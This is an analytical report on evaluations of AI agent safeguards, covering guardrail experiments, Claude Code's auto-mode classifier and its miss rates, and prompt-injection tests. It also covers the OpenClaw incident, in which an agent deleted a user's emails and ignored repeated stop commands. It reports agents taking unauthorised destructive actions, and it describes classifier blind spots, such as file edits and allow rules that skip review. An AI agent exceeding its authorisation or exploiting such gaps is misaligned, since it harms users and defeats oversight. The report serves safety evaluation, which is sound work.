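- Claude Haiku 4.5: 43.1 − 33.3 − 33.3 + 38.2 = +14.7 points

On their face, these numbers mean that the two protections reinforce each other with one model and interfere with each other in the other. But each rate comes from only 72 sessions. If the sessions are independent, a measured rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/72, and the variances of the four rates add up:

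$$SE(I) = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4} \frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{72}}$$

This gives a standard error of 8.5 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 11.3 for Haiku 4.5. The 95% intervals are about −28 to +6 and −8 to +37, so neither interaction is clearly different from zero.

The advisor's effect, calculated from the same cells, is clearer for one of the models. Each entry gives the estimate and its standard error in percentage points:

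| Quantity | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor's effect, guardrails off | −8.3 ± 6.9 | −4.9 ± 8.0 |
| Advisor's effect, guardrails on | −19.4 ± 5.0 | +9.8 ± 8.1 |
| Average of the two | −13.9 ± 4.3 | +2.5 ± 5.7 |
| Interaction (second row minus first) | −11.1 ± 8.5 | +14.7 ± 11.3 |

The advisor clearly helped GPT-5.4-mini with the guardrails on, but its effect could be zero with them off. This doesn't show that the advisor needs the guardrails, because the difference between the two effects is uncertain. The statistician Andrew Gelman described the mistake of inferring a difference from such results in a 2005 blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. In his example, one experiment gives an effect of 25 ± 10 and another gives 10 ± 10. Only the first effect is clearly different from zero, but the difference between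 them is 15 ± 14, which is too uncertain to show that they differ.

### Why interactions need more data

The last two rows of the table use the same four rates. The average effect is half the sum of the advisor's two effects, and the interaction is the difference between them. The sum and the difference have the same standard error, so the interaction's standard error is exactly twice that of the average effect.

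An interaction as large as the average effect needs four times as much data to detect with the same power. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) treats half the size of the average effect as a reasonable default for an interaction. This raises the requirement to 16 times, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have a 10% chance of detecting an interaction of that size. If it did detect the interaction, the estimate would on average be more than three times too large.

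For GPT-5.4-mini, the estimated interaction is about 80% of the average effect, so the factor is about six. An 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of 11.1 points would require roughly 330 sessions per cell instead of 72. Even 330 may be too few, because the 72 sessions were two trials each of 36 groups of attacks, and trials in the same group probably have related outcomes.

The evidence that the advisor works differently with the two models is stronger. With guardrails on, its effects differ by 29.2 points (standard error 9.5). But this is the most striking contrast in the grid, so it probably overstates the true difference. The gap also partly reflects how well the attacker happened to do, because Lee and colleagues generated new attacks for each model, although one of their table captions describes the attacks as identical. They used one random seed per model and say the largest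 effects need confirmation with repeated seeds.

### A different pattern during an accident

In the other four cells, the plant develops a small coolant leak during the run:

| Protection | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| Advisor only | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Guardrails only | 29.2% | 44.4% |
| Both | 29.2% | 33.3% |

Here the advisor seems to have helped Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4-mini did worse with the advisor alone than with no protection. The advisor lowered each model's attack success rate by about 3 points on average across both scenarios and both guardrail settings. Anyone who saw only the steady-state results with guardrails on would expect the advisor to help one model and harm the other.

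The guardrails lowered GPT-5.4-mini's rate by 11.1 points when the advisor was on and raised it by 5.6 when the advisor was off. In the text, Lee and colleagues attribute the 11.1-point reduction to the cells without the advisor, which contradicts their table. The table also doesn't support their conclusion that the model, and not the rest of the configuration, determines whether guardrails help or harm. For each model, the guardrails lowered the rate in some settings and raised it in others. Averaged over all settings, they lowered the rate by 6.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 2.1 for Haiku 4.5. With standard errors of about 3.5 and 4.0, neither average change is clearly different from zero.

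### Why a guardrail might depend on the model

Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails act only on output the software can classify, such as an action request, a cited procedure or an escalation. In their account, more of Haiku 4.5's harmful turns were ordinary prose, which the software did not classify. During those turns, the guardrails would be enabled but have nothing to act on, like the BusyBox debugging option whose code was missing from the compiled program.

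This could explain why guardrails did little for Haiku 4.5, but not why they would make it less safe, since a guardrail that never acts should leave the rate unchanged. The steady-state increase from 33.3% to 43.1% with the advisor on may be due to chance.

The advisor is a language model, so its judgement changes when the model does. In the logs, the advisor running on Haiku 4.5 approved a substantial share of the attackers' requests that it vetoed when running on GPT-5.4-mini. An organisation that replaces the model throughout its system may therefore weaken a safety layer without changing any setting that controls it.

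The veto is another reason to expect an interaction between the two protections. In the mode these cells used, the advisor can report concerns but cannot veto actions by itself. The advisor-veto guardrail presumably gives it that power, and does nothing without an advisor. Only the configuration with both protections would then have a working veto, which would help if the advisor recognises attacks.

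Changing the model changes both the operators and the advisor, so the grid cannot show which of them caused a difference. Running Haiku 4.5 operators with a GPT-5.4-mini advisor, and the reverse, would separate the two effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about how much a set of guardrails reduces attack success is incomplete unless it names the model.

### The same 149 sessions for every model

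To remove the attacker's luck from the comparison, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against both models and two open-weight ones, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-35B. Each model received the same messages in the same order. The order of the first two models reversed:

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid, new attacks for each model | 23.7% | 37.5% |
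| Replay of 149 fixed sessions | 11.4% | 8.7% |

In the replay, 13 attacks succeeded with Haiku 4.5 and 17 with the other model, which is too small a difference to establish that Haiku is safer. But the replay does not confirm the large disadvantage Haiku had in the grid, and the gap between the models changed by 16.5 points, probably too much for chance alone.

One plausible reason for the reversal is that the attacker in the grid could adapt to each model's responses, while a recorded session continues the same way whatever the model does. Lee and colleagues also filtered the recordings, for example by removing sessions with ambiguous scores, and generated some of them against one particular model. The replay contains no sessions from the steady-state cell with both protections, where GPT-5.4-mini did best, but this does not explain the reversal, because removing that cell from the full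 grid still leaves average rates of about 27% for GPT-5.4-mini and 37% for Haiku 4.5. A fixed set of attacks makes a comparison fairer in one respect, but its results may not transfer to an attacker who adapts.

None of the 149 sessions defeated all four models, and 50 defeated at least one. Lee and colleagues describe the models' weaknesses as almost disjoint and suggest that a panel of different models, each able to veto an action, could stop attacks that would defeat any single model. But each model fails in only about a tenth of sessions, so little overlap is expected by chance. If the models failed independently, about 55 sessions would defeat at least one of them, and there would be about a 2% chance that at least one session defeated all four. The actual failures overlap slightly more than they would if they were independent. The panel's figure of zero successful attacks is also an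 upper bound on its benefit, as the paper acknowledges, because nobody attacked an actual panel.

### Do stacked guardrails fail independently?

Developers often justify several layers of protection by multiplying their failure rates. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this reasoning with 560 agent actions that a safety layer should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

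| Pair of layers | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Yang converts the joint rate into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

*P*<sub>joint</sub> is the share of harmful actions that every layer misses, and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, *n* = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. For the rules and the judge, *n* is about 2.1. These figures count an action as caught if a layer refers it to a person. If referrals count as misses, *n* is about 1.2 to 1.4 layers for the two judges and about 1.9 to 2.1 for the rules and the judge. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

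The result for rules and judges does not prove that their errors are independent, because the data were too imprecise for any of these pairs to pass Yang's equivalence test. Yang also did not test an attacker who adapted to the layers, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. Independent errors also help less if a layer makes many of them. The rules missed 52.9% of a separate set of cloud and infrastructure actions, which they were not written to cover. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's overall misses by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had let through.

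*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar overlap. Attackers plant false passages among the building regulations that its system looks up. A layer that filters the retrieved passages contributed 0.435 on the study's measure when used alone, but only 0.148 when a second layer was checking the answers, because the filter removed the same passages the second layer would have rejected.

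Measuring the layers separately can also mislead when an attacker targets the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked six safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. The attacks used 100 harmful requests, with three independent attempts at each:

| Estimate for the six safeguards together | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
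| Product of the separate rates, as if independent | about 14% |
| Requests that got past every safeguard in separate attacks | 47% |
| Direct attacks on the assembled stack | 57% |

The best of the six safeguards allowed 65% of attacks by itself, and adding the other five reduced that by only about 7 points. Much of the overlap between the safeguards arose because attackers can get the model to answer some requests more easily than others, whichever safeguard is present. Several safeguards also did almost nothing against these attacks.

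Combining the safeguards also made the system more restrictive. With a seventh safeguard, a model trained to recognise harmful text, the stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. Of those 83, 60 were also refused by at least one safeguard tested alone, but the other 23 were refused by none. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute those 23 refusals to safeguards that alter what the model generates instead of only blocking it. Stacking can also break a safeguard. *The Price of Safety* (2026) nested four defences for an agent's memory inside one another, which cut one defence off from the stored memories and made it fail on every question. The researchers noticed because the software crashed, and they warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

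Alotaibi and Ahmed also provide cleaner evidence than NRT-Bench that a safeguard's effect depends on the model. One safeguard runs several slightly altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority response. On the same 100 prompts, it reduced attack success from 76% to 54% for Vicuna, but for Llama-2, which has stronger safety training, the rates were 15% without it and 17% with it. The type of attack also mattered. The seventh safeguard let through 3% of attacks from one search method and 19% from another that tried far fewer prompts. These were single-turn attacks on chat models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about agents.

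### Defences that raise another risk

A defence can also reduce the risk it targets while increasing one that the evaluation does not measure. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models that had changes meant to improve safety, fairness or privacy with their original versions, on risks the changes did not target. The researchers modified 18 of the models themselves and took the other 14 from the defence developers' public releases. Of 166 comparisons, 83 showed a statistically significant increase in another risk, 45 showed a decrease, and 38 were inconclusive.

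Whether a defence raised or lowered another risk sometimes depended on the model. The same kind of safety training raised the privacy risk score of Llama-3.2-1B by 28.3%, meaning its privacy judgements diverged further from people's, but lowered the score of the larger Llama-3.1-8B by 8.9%. To check whether any additional training would have such effects, Meng and colleagues took four cases where a defence had raised another risk and trained the models on mathematics problems instead. The risk fell in two cases and rose in the other two, but by less than with the defence.

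These defences change the model itself, and the study excludes filters that run alongside it, so the study is only indirect evidence about switching on a monitor or an approval step. Its significance tests compare five runs on the same prompts, so they do not account for how results might vary across prompts.

Some tests can miss such a side effect. After one safety modification, a Mistral model refused direct requests for private information as often as before. But when Meng and colleagues used prompts designed to extract email addresses from the model's training data, its leakage rate was 60% higher than the original model's.

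## Claude Code's permission modes: one agent with several levels of protection

Lee and colleagues switched ten guardrails on or off as a block. Claude Code offers finer steps. Its user picks one of six permission modes, which determine what the agent may do without approval, and can change the mode during a session while the model and the task stay the same. Anthropic's *permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, describes these modes:

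| Mode | What the agent can do without the user's approval |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project and run read-only commands |
| Accept edits | The same, plus edit files in the working directory and run common file commands there, including deletion |
| Plan | Explore the project and write a plan, with edits blocked until the user accepts it |
| Auto | Anything that a second model, the classifier, does not block |
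| Don't ask | Only what Manual mode permits without a prompt or a rule allows; everything else fails |
| Bypass | Almost everything |

Users can add rules on top of a mode. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, including bypass. A few deletions, such as removing the home directory, still trigger a prompt or a refusal in bypass mode, but users can turn that check off.

The sandbox is separate from the permission modes, and users can combine the two. A permission mode determines whether a command may start, while the sandbox limits what a running command can reach. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, rates the sandbox as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. Bypass mode needs no upkeep but offers no protection. Anthropic built auto mode for people who would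 otherwise choose bypass.

### One command in auto mode

Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' mistakes. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. Claude listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, such a command goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code compares the command with the user's rules. A deny rule would stop it, an ask rule would bring up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule for this exact command would let it run. Here no rule matches.
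2. Claude Code lets read-only actions and most edits inside the working directory through without review, on the reasoning that version control lets the user inspect and undo such edits. Edits to sensitive locations, such as Claude Code's own settings, do not get this exemption. Deleting branches on a server is a shell command, so it goes on to the classifier.
3. The classifier's first stage answers with a single token, yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it finds no problem, the command runs.
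4. If the first stage flags the command, a second stage reads the same input and reasons about it before deciding. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and the deletion is irreversible, so the classifier should block it.
5. Claude receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

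Adding the second stage reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. On a set of real dangerous actions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something, and removes tool results, which may contain an attacker's text. A separate probe scans tool results and adds a warning to the agent's context if they look like a prompt injection. Because the classifier doesn't receive tool results, it cannot check facts that appear only there. For instance, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier has no way to check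 whether that number came from a search or the agent made it up.

### Allow rules that would skip the classifier

Because user rules are applied first, an allow rule can let a command skip the later steps. Many people who tire of prompts in Manual mode write a rule that permits every Python command, and a Python command can do almost anything. If that rule stayed active in auto mode, the commands most capable of damage would never reach the classifier.

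Anthropic foresaw this interaction. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that allow arbitrary code to run, and when the session leaves auto mode, it restores them. Narrow rules, such as one that permits a project's test command, stay active throughout. For a Python command, the combinations work out like this:

| | No broad rule | Rule allowing all Python commands |
|---|---|---|
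| Manual mode | The user answers a prompt | Runs without review |
| Auto mode, if the rule stayed active | The classifier reviews it | Runs without review |
| Auto mode, as Anthropic built it | The classifier reviews it | The classifier reviews it |

For someone with the broad rule, switching from auto mode to Manual therefore removes a check on Python commands, although Manual sounds stricter. Many users have such a rule. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. It is unclear whether these last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Even if they cover only those with a rule, about 24% of active users had a rule this broad.

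The engineering post warns that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete, and one omission has since been found. Claude Code's Monitor tool also runs shell commands, but until version 2.1.236, auto mode left allow rules for it active. If a user had allowed the whole tool, its commands skipped the classifier. Trajectory Labs used an earlier version, 2.1.205, in the test described below.

Bypass mode can also weaken other protections. If a user starts an interactive terminal session with bypass mode available but not active, Claude Code doesn't enforce the restrictions of plan mode. The model is still instructed not to edit, but any edit it attempts will go through. Claude Code can also, by default, retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode the retry needs no approval. A record that lists only "plan mode" or "sandbox on" would show neither effect.

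### What each evaluation counted

Anthropic has published five results that compare auto mode with people or measure what the classifier misses:

| Evaluation | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorised | 17% missed |
| Synthetic leaks, March 2026 | 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
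| Paid testers, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Auto mode blocked 89%, testers 13.6% |
| Apollo Research, mid-2026 | Attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Miss rate fell from 12% to 7% |
| Flagged sessions, May to June 2026 | Real sessions that Anthropic's safety software had picked out | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% with auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval |

The 17% corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the classifier on this set, which may make the result too favourable. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who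 says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history.

For the August experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did not run it.) The testers refused 143 of the commands, and auto mode blocked 937. The overlap follows from two other published figures:

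| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Two features of this test probably widened the gap. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. The vendor also inserted the commands from outside, so presumably nothing the user had said made them look authorised, whereas most of the misses in March came from misjudging what the user had authorised.

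Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode and gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both the shared and the unseen attacks, so it partly reflects fixes for attacks Anthropic already knew about. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and lessons but gives no miss rates, so Anthropic is the only source for these numbers.

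Of the five, only the analysis of flagged sessions measures harm in ordinary use. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows in a production database. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety software flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto sessions. Then 63 manual and 72 auto sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. Users also chose their own mode, and perhaps used different modes for different work.

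### Why there is no single miss rate

A miss rate pooled across the three kinds of cases mostly reflects how many of each kind the researchers produced. The classifier missed about 182 of 2,105 cases, or 8.6%, across the 52 overeager actions, 1,000 synthetic leaks and 1,053 inserted commands. If Anthropic had generated 5,000 leaks and the classifier had missed them at the same rate, the pooled figure would be 6.7%, even though the classifier would be no better.

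What a user needs is the expected number of harmful actions that get through, say per 1,000 sessions:

$$H = \sum_i a_i\, m_i$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the number of dangerous actions of type *i* that the agent attempts in 1,000 sessions, and *m<sub>i</sub>* is the share of them that the classifier misses. The classifier tests estimate *m<sub>i</sub>* for a few types, but none estimates *a<sub>i</sub>*. The percentages for flagged sessions can't be used to estimate *a<sub>i</sub>* either, because they have a different denominator and count harm that has already happened.

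The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. The current documentation lists Sonnet 5 as the default, and users have been able to choose another model since version 2.1.302. As with the safety advisor in the simulated control room, a new model may have a different miss rate even when the setting stays the same.

### Prompt injection with the safeguard on and off

Trajectory Labs measured something else again, the share of prompt injection attacks that succeed against the whole agent. The first section gave its results for Codex. The same 72 scenarios, repeated ten times each, produced these attack success rates:

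| | Safeguard on | Safeguard off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% (auto mode) | 0.09% on average (bypass mode) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% (Auto-review) | 19.03% (Full Access) |

If the 0.09% is an average over three models with 720 attempts each, it amounts to two successes in 2,160. Turning on auto mode removed at most those two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test is therefore good evidence that these Claude models resist this set of attacks, but it provides almost no evidence of how much auto mode adds, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. GPT-5.6 Sol left far more attacks for auto-review to stop, so auto-review's 13-point reduction cannot be compared with auto mode's.

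The zero also has a margin of error. If attacks truly succeed with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$1-0.05^{1/720} \approx 0.4\% \qquad\qquad 1-0.05^{1/72} \approx 4.1\%$$

The first limit applies if all 720 attempts against a model are independent. If the ten repeats of a scenario always end the same way, there are effectively only 72 observations, and the second limit applies. The correct limit is somewhere between the two. Running the same scenarios against three models doesn't help much, since it adds no new kinds of attack. The 42 successes against Codex could likewise have come from as few as five scenarios.

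Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker could adapt to auto mode itself. The test also left out the browser safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's Chrome extensions. These might have lowered the rates for Codex, which failed more often on browser tasks.

### Tests by people outside Anthropic

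Anthropic ran or commissioned every test so far, and it benefits if customers trust auto mode. It did publish unflattering results. In its March post, the company calls 17% "the honest number" and says that auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully. But it also chose a low bar for comparison, an average user clicking through prompts. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests wear people down, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

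Some independent evidence exists. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" in a system where other people's jobs have similar names. A fixed policy defined which items the user had authorised the agent to touch. The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something:

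| Type of action | Unsafe | Unsafe and allowed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed. The unsafe edits happened when the agent could not find the expected command and changed a project file that recorded the state of the system. Auto mode might block a command to cancel someone else's job, yet allow an edit that removed the job from the list. Step 2 of the decision process assumes edits inside a project are easy to undo, which is less true when a file in the project controls live equipment.

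Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because their requests deliberately place authorised and forbidden targets side by side. The simulation probably also encouraged risky edits by keeping the system's state in files the agent could easily reach. Their comparison of auto mode with bypass mode on the same requests is more informative. The agent completed 42 of 128 tasks safely (32.8%) in auto mode and 38 (29.7%) in bypass mode. Each request was run only once, so chance could explain the four-task difference.

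A second test concerns harm that does not appear in a command's text. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project's own Makefile defines what it does, so it could delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares approval systems on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 development requests that can go wrong in various ways, and YoloFS-Ext has 102 in which a harmless-looking command starts a destructive tool. With auto mode, 14.8% of the SABER tasks and 62.7% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm.

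These figures come from a test with GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, as the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier, so they do not describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The agent did somewhat worse without any approval system, at 19.7% and 71.6%, but it ran in a different harness, so the difference can't be attributed to auto mode.

One comparison did keep the harness and both models fixed. Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and then shows the approving model what changed. Harmful outcomes dropped to 10.0% of the SABER tasks and 6.9% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks. The researchers designed YoloFS-Ext around the weakness that Caper addresses, and no attacker tried to deceive Caper, so the reduction on YoloFS-Ext is probably close to a best case. Still, it supports their explanation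 that the classifier fails on such tasks because it lacks information. A stricter classifier with the same information would also block harmless commands that look identical to harmful ones.

Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* says that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in late August that prompt injection attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode had succeeded in three or four of five runs. This is compatible with Trajectory Labs' average of zero over 72 scenarios, because an attack outside that set can still work most of the time, and attackers will repeat whichever attack works.

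### A catch rate weighted by use

The protection that users get in practice also depends on which mode they run. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode in June 2026, when auto mode was still something users had to choose. The testers' experiment gives catch rates for the other modes, so a rough average is possible:

$$C = \sum_c w(c)\,k(c)$$

The weight *w*(*c*) is the share of sessions in mode *c*, as in the earlier formula for deployed risk, and *k*(*c*) is the share of dangerous commands caught in that mode: 0% in bypass, 13.6% in Manual and 89% in auto. The calculation ignores the remaining modes and assumes that sessions stay in the mode they start in, that dangerous commands are equally common in every mode, and that the experiment's rates hold in real use.

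| Assumed mix of sessions | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|
| 25% bypass, 75% Manual | about 10% |
| 25% bypass, 75% auto | about 67% |
| 25% bypass, 75% auto, with a classifier that catches 95% | about 71% |
| 15% bypass, 85% auto | about 76% |

Anthropic does not say how many of the other sessions in June used auto mode, so on these assumptions the true figure was between 10% and 67%. The last two rows show that moving a tenth of all sessions from bypass to auto would catch more than raising the classifier's rate from 89% to 95%.

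The assumption of equal danger is the weakest, because people may choose bypass for long, unattended jobs that involve more commands. If bypass sessions averaged twice as many dangerous commands as other sessions, they would account for 40% of the total, and the second row would fall from 67% to 53%. The first row would rise if people were more careful with their own projects than the testers were with someone else's. If they caught half of the dangerous commands in Manual mode, it would rise to about 38%.

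### A default that changed in stages

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve every file edit and shell command by default. Anthropic introduced auto mode on March 24 as a preview for the Team plan and made it available to everyone on July 10 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, and *PSA* (Hall, 2026) confirms this date. Customers on Claude Enterprise, the Claude API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft still had to opt in, so that their administrators could review the change.

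That exception has since ended. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described this version on September 28. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against version 2.1.322 on November 12, gives the same default. Sessions still start in Manual mode if the organisation has Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or if the chosen model does not support auto mode.

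A new default mainly affects people who never chose a mode. People who had already chosen a different mode kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Many of the June bypass sessions probably belonged to people who had chosen bypass, so the change may have moved far more people out of Manual than out of bypass. If so, the second row of the table is closer to the current situation than the fourth.

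In auto mode, Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website. More actions per session mean more chances for a miss, so harm per session can rise even if the miss rate per action stays the same.

Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed had changed what auto mode permits. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, block recursive deletions outright. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. These users add restrictions where a mistake would do the most harm, so a test of auto mode's default settings probably overstates their risk.

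An evaluator can easily test the wrong mode. Automated tests often start Claude Code with the "-p" flag, which runs it without a person present. Since version 2.1.302, such runs begin in Manual mode unless the tester sets another, and Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval. A tester who writes "auto" in the project's settings file gets the same result, because Claude Code ignores that value there. The agent would look safer than the one interactive users run because it could do much less. In earlier versions, switching off telemetry (the reporting of usage data to Anthropic) could cause some of these runs to start in auto mode, which changed the safeguard being tested.

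## A safety instruction lost in a summary: the OpenClaw inbox deletion and its laboratory counterpart

An evaluator who copies every setting correctly can still miss a feature that only takes effect in long sessions, such as context compaction. When an agent's history approaches the context window (the most text its model can read at once), the harness has a model write a short summary, and the agent continues from that instead of the full history. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent no longer sees it. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, blamed such an omission for the deletion of her emails in February 2026, in posts that Willison reproduces.

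### What Yue reported

Yue was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that handles email and other chores, on a Mac mini. She asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she wrote that this triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. It then started deleting. Her screenshot shows a command to trash everything from before February 15 that was not on a keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked what it was doing, then told it three times to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes.

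Nearly everything public about the incident comes from Yue. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, relies on her posts, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on one press article about them. Accounts of the damage differ. The database describes an attempt to delete emails, while the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds. The screenshot supports Yue's report that the agent issued deletion commands. It does not show the compacted summary, and nobody has independently confirmed her explanation that the instruction was lost there.

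Yue was unsure about part of the cause. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* adds that she made the request while the agent was archiving old mail in other accounts. A summary of that session could have failed to distinguish a job she had authorised from one that still needed her approval.

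Still, nothing in Yue's account suggests that she changed the model or the request when she moved to the real inbox, and her other settings were probably the same too. In terms of the earlier risk formula, the tasks changed while the configuration stayed the same. According to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation in the openskynet project, compaction is on by default and starts when a session nears the limit of the context window. It was presumably on during the trial but never ran. In weeks of working with small inboxes, Yue had therefore learned about the risk only on tasks too short to trigger compaction.

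### The same request with 460 emails

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tried to reproduce the incident. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and compaction started at 100,000, using OpenClaw's summarising prompt. Afterwards, a scripted user sent phrases such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

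The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. When the scripted user repeated the original instruction in the first message after compaction, that number fell to 13. The 100 sessions continue only 20 independent runs, each resumed five times from the same summary, so the zero before compaction is compatible with a true deletion rate of up to about 14%.

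The agent was also further through the job after compaction, and might have become more likely to delete anyway. But the repeated instruction was the only difference between the sets of sessions with 30 and 13 deletions, so its absence probably explains much of the increase. The instruction appeared in only 5 of the 20 summaries, although OpenClaw's prompt has a section for the user's constraints. Deletions followed in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary omitted the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 whose summary included it.

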